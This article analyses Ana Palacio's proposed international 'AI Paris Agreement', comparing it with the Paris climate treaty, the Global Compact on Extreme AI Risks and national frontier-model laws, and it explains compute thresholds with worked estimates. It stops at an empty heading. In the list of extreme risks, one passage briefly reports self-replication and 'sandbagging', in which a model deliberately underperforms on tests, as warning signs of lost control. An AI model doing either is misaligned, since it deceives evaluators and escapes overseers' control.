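# What an international "AI Paris Agreement" would contain: frontier model definitions, scrutiny thresholds, incident reporting and shared evaluation standards

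## What is the proposed AI Paris Agreement?

The "AI Paris Agreement" is a proposed international accord on the most capable AI systems. Ana Palacio set it out in *What AI Governance Demands*, an opinion article published by Project Syndicate on 13 July 2026. Palacio was Spain's foreign minister from 2002 to 2004 and is a former general counsel of the World Bank Group, according to the author's note in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a reprint of the article in Pearls and Irritations. The proposal is named after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which each state sets its own target, reports on it and submits to review by the others. Palacio wants an AI agreement that is as adaptable but has much stricter checks.

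The proposed accord that Palacio describes is separate from the Paris AI Action Summit and the Paris Call, which have similar names. The summit was a gathering of political leaders and companies in February 2025. The Paris Call is a declaration from November 2026, four months after Palacio's article.

### The basic terms

An AI model of the kind at issue consists of a very large collection of numbers, called model weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are set through training rather than by hand. Computers run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, compare each output with the right one (the actual next word of a passage, for example), and adjust the weights slightly to bring the next output closer. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a file, and anyone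 with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer's consent, which is why governments worry so much about theft of weights.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, and legal definitions of the term differ.

One way to define a frontier model is by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips would need about four months. In its advice to the AI summit in Seoul, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gave the usual reason for regulating by compute, which is that highly capable models take far more of it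 to train than other models do, so a rule based on compute can apply only to them. It recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Compute measures the computing power a developer used to build a model. Finding out what the model can do requires a capability evaluation, which tests its abilities, especially dangerous ones. Testers might ask the model to find an unknown weakness in software or to guide a non-specialist through a laboratory procedure, and then have experts grade the result.

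### What Palacio proposes

Palacio describes AI as advancing far faster than society's capacity to absorb it through laws, schools, public administration and working habits. Palacio finds the usual debate about how much regulation best balances innovation and safety too narrow, and asks under what conditions societies can live with the technology at all. The answer depends partly on the chips, data centres, electricity and water that AI needs, and on the towns that have to host them, but more on power between states. The United States and China each believe that falling behind would leave them vulnerable, which Palacio calls "a recipe for secrecy, mistrust, pre-emption, and unchecked acceleration".

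The proposal itself takes up one paragraph. It has seven elements:

- definitions of frontier models that all parties share
- thresholds for enhanced scrutiny, the extra duties that begin once a model crosses a line
- incident reporting, which would be mandatory
- common standards for evaluating models
- protection of model weights
- rules for using AI in sensitive sectors
- independent testing of any system that could endanger cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decision-making

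Technical bodies would review and strengthen each element over time, and political bodies would impose consequences on parties that ignored their commitments. A narrow tool in a low-risk setting would need little oversight, while a frontier model that could affect biological design or military operations would face strict requirements and, "in extreme cases, intervention". Both states and companies would have responsibilities.

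Palacio's proposal borrows from both climate diplomacy and nuclear non-proliferation. From the climate agreement it takes broad participation, voluntary commitments and regular updates, which suit a technology that would soon make a fixed text outdated. But the climate model also depends on reliable measurement and mutual pressure, and Palacio thinks AI has too little of either, because its output is hard to verify, its capabilities spread easily once they exist as software, and the two leading powers distrust each other. Nuclear non-proliferation regimes have operated under similar distrust for decades, and Palacio concludes from them that testing, limits and verification have to compensate for weak trust.

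The two halves of the proposal are harder to reconcile than the article suggests. The climate-style commitments are voluntary, yet incident reporting would be mandatory and a political body would punish the negligent. Palacio answers the charge that all this would stifle innovation by arguing that nobody would board an aircraft or take a new drug if safety depended on the manufacturer's goodwill. That is true, but aircraft manufacturers do not set their own safety targets and then report on their own progress, so the comparison supports compulsory approval, which goes well beyond voluntary commitments.

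The nuclear half has critics too. On the same day as Palacio's article, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published a paper objecting to treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap (NIPP 2026). NIPP argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states really compete over chips, factories, talent and energy, "for which arms control's machinery was never built". The paper was not a reply to Palacio, and its objection does not apply to most of the seven elements, since testing a model or reporting an accident does not require counting anything like warheads. It does apply to the "limits" that Palacio also wants, because a limit needs something countable.

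Palacio does not specify a compute threshold in FLOP or a deadline for reporting incidents. She also does not include draft text, list the sensitive sectors, or name the bodies that would carry out reviews and impose penalties. These omissions are normal for a newspaper column, but they mean that readers cannot tell whether a particular model would fall under the agreement or what its developer would then have to do. Inspectors would need more precise commitments to check compliance.

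Palacio is firmer on membership, arguing that the framework cannot be a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China, and that developing economies, "middle powers", companies, universities and civil society must all have a voice in it.

### An earlier article of the same name

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, last updated on 11 February 2025, used the phrase before Palacio. It made the same comparison and expressed doubts about binding treaties. The climate agreement legally obliges states to submit targets that grow stronger over time, but not to meet them, so the pressure to comply is reputational. Some states therefore promise little, and states that have missed their own targets are slow to criticise others.

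The writer expected the two most important states, the United States and China, to be even more reluctant about AI than about climate. American scholars worry that regulation at home would help Chinese firms. China has stayed out of agreements such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, by some accounts because it would rather write global norms than adopt Western ones. Donald Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. According to the article, most experts who compare AI and climate governance would rather copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments but has no power to bind them. The writer still saw some value in a broad agreement, largely as a sign that diplomacy remained possible.

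The independent testing and penalties that Palacio proposes address the complaint about weak pledges, but they strengthen the other complaint, about participation. The Kyoto Protocol, the stricter climate treaty that came before Paris, had binding targets, and the Harvard International Review article suggests that this strictness helped keep the United States out. An AI agreement with testing and penalties would require more of its members than Paris does, and Palacio does not explain what would persuade the United States or China to accept it.

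### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

Other proposals are more detailed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also proposes its own treaty, which would set a compute threshold above which developers must accept rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and governance. The design closest to Palacio's whole list is the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, the subject of Strategic Foresight Group's 90-page report *The Essential Convergence* (2026). The Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched the report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, one week before Palacio's article came out and as the United Nations was opening its own dialogue on AI governance in the same city.

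The Group's central claim is that governments have already begun to agree. It finds China and the United States, along with the EU, South Korea, the Emirates, India, South Africa and Brazil, moving towards similar safeguards against four kinds of extreme risk, which the ICT4Peace Foundation, a co-host of the launch, summarised in ICT4Peace's account of the event:

- Cyber operations, in which AI finds software weaknesses and conducts attacks in several stages by itself. The Group worries most about AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and support decisions about a response, where it would shorten the time for thought.
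- Biological and chemical weapons. Non-experts with advanced models can already produce laboratory protocols that approach expert quality.
- Manipulation of public opinion on a scale that earlier propaganda could not reach.
- Irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. Warning signs include self-replication and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test.

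The Compact's minimum safeguards would cover only some of the risks under these headings. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) explains that they target AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that could permanently escape human control. There would be no central regulator.

The proposed agreement has five parts, which Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes with quotations from the report. An international accord would define unacceptable uses of AI. A protocol would set common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks. An exchange would collect reports of incidents, near misses, safety failures and the findings of red teams, who attack a system to expose its faults. A multilateral insurance facility would require developers to meet safety standards before their systems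 could be insured. A "two-key" launch rule would require both the developer and an independent overseer to consent before the most dangerous scientific models could be released.

The insurance pillar looks the weakest because insurers set prices from records of past losses, and the argument for the Compact is that some AI failures may leave no chance to learn from them.

Strategic Foresight Group's most original idea is what it calls demand-side governance, which gives a role to countries that build no frontier models. Most AI rules bind developers, and so depend on the few states where developers work. Under demand-side governance, importing countries set conditions for any AI system on their markets, through certification, procurement rules or compulsory insurance, and developers comply because they want the customers. This gives Brazil or South Africa some leverage over companies in California.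 They have less leverage over a model whose weights anyone can download, and none over a model that a company uses only in-house. Refusing to buy an AI system also doesn't protect a country from a pathogen engineered with that system's help.

### Which details come from the Group

Press coverage attributes two specific figures to the Compact, a compute band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and a reporting window of about 72 hours. One figure is better sourced than the other, and neither appears in the executive summary's case for the Compact.

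The Group proposed the band itself. The Group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, said at the launch that countries could agree on 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as the level for identifying high-risk models, according to ICT4Peace. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reposted three days before the launch, also credits the idea to the Group, on condition that the band is revised as algorithms improve. It adds a second test, capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art, which Waslekar's remarks at the launch did not include. The band is not yet specific enough to be a legal threshold, because a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would count as high-risk if the threshold were at the bottom of the band but not if it were at the top.

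Testing before deployment and a shared record of incidents also come from the Group. The report finds states converging on a set of safeguards that includes testing before deployment. The shared record is the exchange in the third pillar, and at the launch Waslekar called for a "register of dangerous incidents".

The 72-hour limit for reporting incidents seems to be a commentator's suggestion rather than part of the report. In the commentary that GCSP reposted, the figure first appears as a feature of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers. The commentator then recommends it more widely because it would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but doesn't attribute it to the Group. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal did attribute it to the report on 14 July, in *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. But that article follows the commentary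 almost point by point, down to the examples of incidents, so it is poor evidence of what the report contains. Neither Waslekar's remarks nor the published descriptions of the incident exchange include a time limit.

With the origins sorted out, the Compact can be set beside Palacio's list.

| Palacio's element | Nearest counterpart in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Definitions of frontier models | Training compute of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP |
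| Thresholds for enhanced scrutiny | The same band |
| Mandatory incident reporting | International exchange for incidents and near misses |
| Shared evaluation standards | Protocol with common standards for frontier risks |
| Protection of model weights | One of the safeguards on which the Group finds states converging |
| Rules for sensitive sectors | Importing countries' procurement and certification rules |
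| Independent testing | Independent overseer's consent under the two-key rule |

Palacio and the Group differ most on enforcement. Palacio wants political bodies that can punish, while the Group relies on markets and insurers. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, praised the result as "a rather light form of regulation" in a speech at the launch (Greminger, 2026, *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*). His centre co-hosted the event, so his praise is not neutral.

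The claim of convergence also needs some caution, because Strategic Foresight Group is trying to create the trend it reports. Its *Existential Risks* (2026) records that since January 2025 the Group has been working with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, to bring about agreement on extreme risks among countries with substantial AI capabilities. The agreement it finds is often about which subjects matter more than about what developers must do. The best example is testing before deployment. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and expressly rejects mandatory licensing. The European Union imposes legal obligations on the most capable models. The Forbes commentary counts both as convergence, though a developer that declined to take part would break the rules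 only in Europe.

Other observers of the same summer saw the United States and China drawing apart, as in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In December 2026, Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control. Krasodomski added that the United States and China must be on board, a condition that also applies to Palacio's proposal.

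## How does the Paris climate agreement work, and would its method suit AI?

Members of the Paris Agreement share the goal of holding global warming well below 2°C and trying to keep it to 1.5°C. Each country decides how much to contribute, and the agreement sets no emissions target for any of them. This method is usually called pledge and review.

### From pledge to stocktake

Four articles of the *Paris Agreement* set out how it works. Its parent treaty is the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose secretariat publishes the agreement's text.

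Under Article 4, every party must prepare a "nationally determined contribution" and submit a new one every five years. The secretariat keeps them in a public registry. Each party must supply enough information for others to understand its contribution, and may revise it at any time to make it more ambitious.

Article 13 requires each party to regularly submit an inventory of the greenhouse gases it emits and absorbs, compiled using methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Each party must also provide information that lets others track its progress. Technical experts check the submission against the common reporting rules and point out where the party could improve. The party then discusses its progress with other governments. All of this must happen in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty", with extra flexibility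 for developing countries that need it.

Under Article 14, the parties also assess their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023. This "global stocktake" is meant to inform their next round of contributions and does not grade parties individually.

Article 15 creates a compliance committee of experts, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and gives it no power to impose penalties. The committee reports to the annual conference of the parties (COP).

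### What the treaty obliges states to do

The Paris Agreement uses "shall" for legal duties and "should", "will" or "aim" for softer expectations. For example, each new contribution "will represent a progression" beyond the last one, and developed countries "should continue taking the lead".

| Legally required | Left to each state |
|---|---|
| Submit a contribution every five years | How large it is and what form the target takes |
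| Pursue domestic measures that aim at the target | Whether the target is reached |
| Report emissions and progress | How fast emissions fall |
| Take part in the review | Whether to act on the reviewers' suggestions |
| Provide climate finance, if a developed country | How much |

A state could therefore make a weak pledge, fail to meet it, report the failure accurately and still comply with the agreement, as long as it had pursued some measures intended to meet the pledge.

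This split partly reconciles two parts of Palacio's proposal that seemed to clash, voluntary commitments and mandatory incident reporting, because reporting is mandatory under the Paris Agreement too. The climate treaty offers no model for the proposal's main departure from it, a political body that would punish negligent parties.

### Why governments gave up on negotiated targets

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, governments bargained over one another's targets, as they do in trade talks, and the agreed targets were legally binding. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, summarises the outcome as an average cut of 5% by 37 countries over a five-year commitment period.

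The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries, including China, from emissions cuts. American politicians concluded that their industries would have to accept limits that a major competitor escaped, and the United States never ratified it. Jared Perlo, a policy researcher, argues that this essentially wrecked the protocol's attempt to cap emissions. In *After Paris* (2025), he draws the lesson for AI that negotiators were too optimistic about what their legislatures would ratify. An AI treaty would have the same trouble in the Senate if it bound American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, and in Beijing if it did the opposite.

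Self-set targets solve the problem of participation, but they can leave every party worse off than necessary. In the game-theory model in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), each party names its own contribution, and then all of them must accept the whole set. Nobody knows how long the others would tolerate delay, so each party gives some weight to the others' interests to avoid a rejection. The weights differ from one pledge to the next, and the resulting set is inefficient, meaning some other set of pledges would be better for everyone.

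### The record after eleven years

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest Emissions Gap Report, released on 21 October 2026, puts global emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that a path that overshoots 1.5°C as little as possible and returns to it by 2100 requires emissions cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, measured from 2025. If governments fully deliver their current pledges, the cuts would be 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

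Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces UNEP's summary, which puts the shortfall in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of what the world emits now. Only about two thirds of countries had submitted new contributions, although submitting one is among the few things the treaty legally requires.

Weak pledges are a bigger problem than broken ones. If every state kept its latest pledge, the world would still warm by 2.6°C this century, against 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). In a summary of the UNEP report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) wrote that many countries need stronger policies to meet their targets, and that those on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than they were heading for anyway. Such countries will do well in a review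 that only compares results with pledges.

Some evidence suggests that the Paris agreement has helped. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year on average from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering projections of future warming and spurring renewable energy. It is impossible to observe how much of the slowdown would have happened without the treaty. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, but this may owe as much to falling costs as to diplomacy, and there is no guarantee that safe AI will become cheap in the same way.

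The United States has left the agreement, rejoined and left again. Its first exit took effect on 4 November 2020, as 21st Century Chronicle reports. The Biden administration rejoined on 19 February 2021 and promised to cut emissions by 50 to 52 per cent, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The second exit followed Article 28, which allows any party to leave on one year's notice. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' formal notification, *United States of America* (2025). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that this departure would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming.

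A presidential memorandum of January 2026 went further, directing the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the parent climate convention and the IPCC, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the exit from the convention to 27 February 2027. After that, a president who wanted to rejoin the Paris agreement would first have to rejoin the convention, because Article 20 opens the agreement only to the convention's parties.

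The US exit from the IPCC is more of a problem for AI governance because, according to Harvard International Review, most experts prefer that panel to a treaty as a model. The United States left even though the panel has no power over its members.

### The failure at Antalya

COP31, the 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overarching agreement. Its president, Murat Kurum, told the closing session, "It seems that there are parties that object to this text," according to Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026). The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries had rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) explains.

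*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out over the wording on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, many of which were ready to adopt the pact despite its flaws. The two accounts disagree about who was unreasonable, but in both, a minority could block a text that most governments would have accepted.

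The treaty survives this because countries' duties to submit climate plans, report and undergo review do not depend on a closing declaration. The conference still adopted decisions on adaptation, technology and support for workers in declining industries.

The failure most relevant to AI is probably that governments could not agree on guidance about the features of national contributions, meaning what a pledge should look like. The item passed automatically to the next session. After eleven years, climate negotiators still have not settled the format of a pledge, even though everyone measures the gas involved in tonnes. When the talks collapsed, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was already in Barbados for an AI safety summit the next day, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026).

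### Does review change what people do?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the Paris Agreement, so Scott Barrett of Columbia University and Astrid Dannenberg of the University of Kassel tested pledge and review in a laboratory. For *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), they had 195 students in Magdeburg play a game for real money in groups of five, with instructions that never mentioned climate.

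Each student received five black chips worth 10 cents each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and a separate fund of €19. Each chip contributed to the common pot paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20, which represented catastrophe. Above 50, the probability of the loss fell linearly, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100 chips.

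Players have a financial incentive to hold back. Suppose a group has just passed 50 and a player considers giving one more red chip, which costs €1. The player would get back 5 cents, and the chance of losing €20 would fall by two percentage points, which is worth another 40 cents. That leaves the player 55 cents worse off on average, although the five players together receive €2.25 of benefit from that €1. Each player leaves with €24 if everyone gives everything, compared with €14.50 if everyone follows self-interest.

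The game followed the order of a climate negotiation. The students each proposed a group target, and the median became the target. They then announced non-binding individual pledges and contributed in two stages, seeing after each stage what the others had given. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades had no direct effect on players' earnings.

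Review affected what players promised more than what they gave. Targets rose significantly when review came after the pledges or at the end, and pledges rose at least weakly in all three versions with review. Contributions did not clearly rise in any of them. The best result came when players knew in advance that there would be a review at the end. Those groups gave 19% more than groups without review, and their average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. An improvement of that size would be worth having, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance alone about one time in nine (P = .112), and the differences in the other two versions were further from significance.

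Free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg defined as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, caused much of the failure. The 11 most successful groups had only one free rider in total, while the six groups that failed completely averaged 1.66 each. The free riders' behaviour also led players who had been more cooperative to contribute less in the second stage.

The timing of the grades also mattered. Players who pledged a lot got better grades from one another when grading came straight after the pledges, but worse grades when it came at the end, because they had often failed to deliver. Judging governments on their AI plans would likewise reward high pledges that often go unmet.

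The game involved five students in a computer room rather than 190 governments, and its conditions were in some ways easier than those in the real world. Players knew exactly what everyone else had given, whereas real climate pledges are hard to compare because they come in different forms (total emissions, emissions per unit of output, cuts against a forecast). Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm, and they advised combining it with other measures, such as narrower agreements with rewards and penalties.

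### Where AI differs from emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so UNEP can add up countries' pledges, subtract them from what is needed and publish the gap. AI pledges can't be added up this way, because AI risk has no common unit and the dangers are of different kinds, from engineered pandemics to systems that escape control. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, studies when an agreement to limit AI development should relax its limits. Finke finds that the conditions that would best show that risk has fallen, such as progress in safety research, are generally the hardest to establish beyond dispute. Training compute can be counted, but a careful developer and a reckless one can use the same amount.

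Emissions also average out, so if one country misses its target by a million tonnes, another can make up the difference. Safety at one AI company does not make up for negligence at another. If a developer loses control of a dangerous model, or thieves publish its weights, people everywhere may suffer however well other developers behaved. The lowest standard therefore matters more than the average, and a treaty that lets each party choose its own standard sets no minimum. This is the most serious weakness of the analogy, because voluntary targets made broad membership of the Paris Agreement possible.

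The Paris timetable would also be too slow for AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. National contributions submitted every five years would be out of date long before the next ones were due, and the first stocktake, eight years after adoption, would cover technology that nobody had seen at the signing.

A government that neglects its climate target saves money, while one that skips AI safety tests may hope to gain a military or economic lead. Perlo notes that the dispute over China's status as a developing country never involved national security fears as strong as those around AI.

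### What makes AI easier

A Paris-style agreement should be easier to carry out for AI than for climate because few companies develop frontier models. The G20's members produce 77% of emissions, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), but each of their governments has to change how millions of people heat homes, drive and farm. A government that promises to have its frontier models tested needs to supervise only a handful of firms, so it has fewer excuses for missing the target, and reviewers could look at every developer individually.

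Common reporting may also do more good in AI than in climate. An emissions inventory does not itself reduce emissions, but a report of a near miss at one AI developer can help another avoid the same accident, even if both governments have set weak targets.

### What one country's contribution might list

Take an imaginary country with two frontier developers. Its contribution could contain entries like these, with all the figures invented:

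- **Models covered:** three models from two companies meet the common definition, and the government expects a fourth within a year.
- **Scrutiny:** developers notify a ministry before large training runs, and outside testers examine each model before release. From next year the same rule will apply to models that companies use only in-house.
- **Incidents:** one national office receives reports. It received eleven last year and sent summaries of all of them to the other parties.
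- **Evaluation:** a public institute runs the agreed tests for cyber and biological abilities and accepts results from two foreign institutes.
- **Capacity:** the institute has 150 staff and will have 200 in two years.

A country without frontier developers would submit something shorter, perhaps its conditions for buying AI systems and a contact point for incidents.

Reviewers could check most of these entries, and a stocktake could combine some of them, for example to calculate the share of frontier developers whose models had undergone outside testing. That share would not measure risk, because even if it reached 90%, a company that goes on to cause a disaster could be in the remaining 10%.

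### Which parts carry over

Parties would need a shared **definition of frontier models**. If each wrote its own, a model could be subject to the agreement in one country and exempt in another. Paris offers a better precedent in Article 13's emissions inventories, which states compile using common methods even though they choose their own targets. A technical body could maintain the definition in the same way, revising it far more often than every five years. It would need authority to revise without unanimous consent, or one government could block any change.

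**Thresholds for scrutiny** could combine a common minimum with national additions. Every state that hosts a frontier developer would accept the minimum. Under the Paris rule of progression, states could tighten their additional rules but not loosen them. States without frontier developers would have lighter duties, much as poorer countries do under the Paris agreement.

**Incident reporting** is the element that best fits the Paris approach to transparency. Reports would be compulsory but non-punitive, so developers would have less reason to hide their mistakes. Palacio's penalties could still apply to concealment. Periodic reporting would not work, because a warning about stolen weights is of little use a year later, but expert reviewers could check the record afterwards for gaps.

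For **shared evaluation standards**, Article 13 offers little beyond common methods and expert review. Climate reviewers work from documents that governments send them, but testing a frontier model requires access to the model itself. A "non-intrusive" review would rule out that access, so Palacio has to look to arms control for this part.

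## What would count as a frontier model?

Palacio's first element is a definition shared by all parties, which existing laws do not provide. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set theirs at 10^26. Agreeing on a number would not be enough, because governments with the same threshold could still disagree about which compute to count and who is responsible for the model.

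### The definitions side by side

| Instrument | Training compute | Other tests | Where the duty falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, or designation by the European Commission | Provider of the model |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same revenue test | Developer |
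| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same revenue test | Developer |
| South Korea's decree | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and wide impact | Operator of the AI system |
| China's TC260 framework | Reportedly near 10^26 | Unclear | Nobody is bound; the framework is guidance |
| US executive order, June 2026 | None | Classified tests of cyber ability | The label attaches to the model; developers take part voluntarily |
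| Great American AI Act (draft) | Close to the state laws | Over $500 million in revenue | Developer |

The AI Act's closest term to "frontier model" is a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will apply the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means. Officials first decide whether a model is general-purpose. It usually is if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP would not qualify, because it can do only one thing.

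Officials then compare the model with the most advanced ones. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among them unless the developer proves otherwise, for instance with low benchmark scores. The developer can't rebut this presumption by pointing to good safeguards, because a model with safeguards still has the abilities that make it risky. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European test is therefore about capability, and the compute threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof. This kind of test keeps up with the technology, but it needs an authority to apply it, and no international body has that authority over AI.

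The American state laws define a frontier model by a computing threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models, trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also required more than $100 million in computing costs. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped this condition and followed California. The Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*) counts "integer or floating-point operations", which prevents a developer from doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers and leaving it out of the total.

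All three states place most duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares universities and small companies, but it would work badly in a treaty because a government laboratory may have no revenue and a start-up can spend billions before it sells anything.

American federal proposals have begun to address this. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, keeps the $500 million test, according to its official summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). The summary gives no compute figure, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition of a frontier model largely matches those of the states. Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's two sponsors, followed it with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill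 dated 22 July. It sets the compute threshold at 10^26 and defines a large developer as one that, over three years, has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. A higher tier, which would face outside assessment, begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory without revenue would still avoid the main duties however much it spent. Officials could raise all these figures but not lower them.

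South Korea's rules, in force since January 2026, apply to AI systems rather than models. A system is one or more models plus the software around them, and one model can be part of hundreds of systems. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the duties fall on a system's operators, but ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says they fall on developers, which are often different companies. According to ZwillGen, a system must meet other conditions besides the compute threshold, including the use of state-of-the-art technology. When the law took effect, the South Korean government believed that no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* later counted a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP. Both could be right,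 because the Korean rules have extra conditions and the two statements were made months apart.

The Chinese entry in the table is the least certain. Its compute figure comes from the Forbes commentary that GCSP reposted, which describes a tier for advanced systems "near the same marker" as South Korea's. That wording is too vague to show that China has accepted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published in September 2025, added loss of control to its list of risks, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The draft standard that China Briefing describes sorts AI applications into five security levels, which is different from defining a frontier model.

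Under the American executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order contains no compute threshold. A model with alarming biological knowledge but mediocre hacking skills could therefore fall outside it. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished the accompanying framework in early August but chose not to publish it. Other governments cannot adopt a definition they are not allowed to read, though the United States may have good reasons to keep the tests secret, since they could show attackers what to look for.

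### How to estimate training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the machines that trained it. The design method uses a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

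Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula holds for a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are instead a "mixture of experts", made up of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. For these, P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a typical token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, and trains on the same 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Using all 2 trillion parameters by mistake would give 4.8 × 10^26, which is twenty times too high and above the American threshold. A treaty that included the formula would need to define P to prevent this mistake.

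The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that peak for 139 days, also perform about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission accepts either method and counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce the total by using less precise arithmetic.

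The Commission also tolerates an error of 30% either way, so the true figure for the 400-billion-parameter model could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. That whole range is far above Europe's threshold, but with a threshold of 10^26, two honest engineers could classify the same model differently. A treaty could deal with this by requiring developers to notify the authorities of any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^25, the lowest figure from which a 30% error could reach 10^26.

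### What goes into the total

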